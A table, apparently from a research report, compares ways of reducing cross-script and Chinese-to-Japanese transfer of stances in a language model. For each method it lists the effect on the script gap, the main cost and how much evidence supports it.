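| Design choice | Chinese-to-Japanese transfer | Script gap | Main cost or risk | Evidence on stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | Lower if shared tokens carry stances | Unchanged | Less useful transfer | Inferred |
| Source labels | Lower if script shows the source | Smaller with the right label | Weaker reading of short, unlabelled text | Inferred |
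| One form for all Chinese | Depends on the form | Removed | Mainland text sets the common stance | Inferred |
| Romanization | Lower for most words | Removed | Lost distinctions between words | Inferred |
| Characters or bytes | Higher if shared tokens carry stances | Uncertain | Text two to six times as long | Inferred |
| New Japanese tokens | Uncertain | Uncertain | Worse summaries | Inferred |
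| More pretraining in Japanese | Probably lower | Probably little change | Lower scores in English | Partly tested, with Chinese questions only |
| More Traditional text | Varies by word | Could shrink or grow | Limited supply of text | Inferred |
| Consistency training | Uncertain | Smaller | Could spread either answer | Inferred |
| Steering by script | Unknown | Almost unchanged | Damage at high strength | Tested on one model |
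| System prompt | Unknown | From 0.35 to 0.02 | Every deployment must include it | Tested on one model, with the answers in the prompt |
| Testing in every script | No direct effect | Reveals it | A few hundred more prompts | Tested in Chinese and English, not Japanese |
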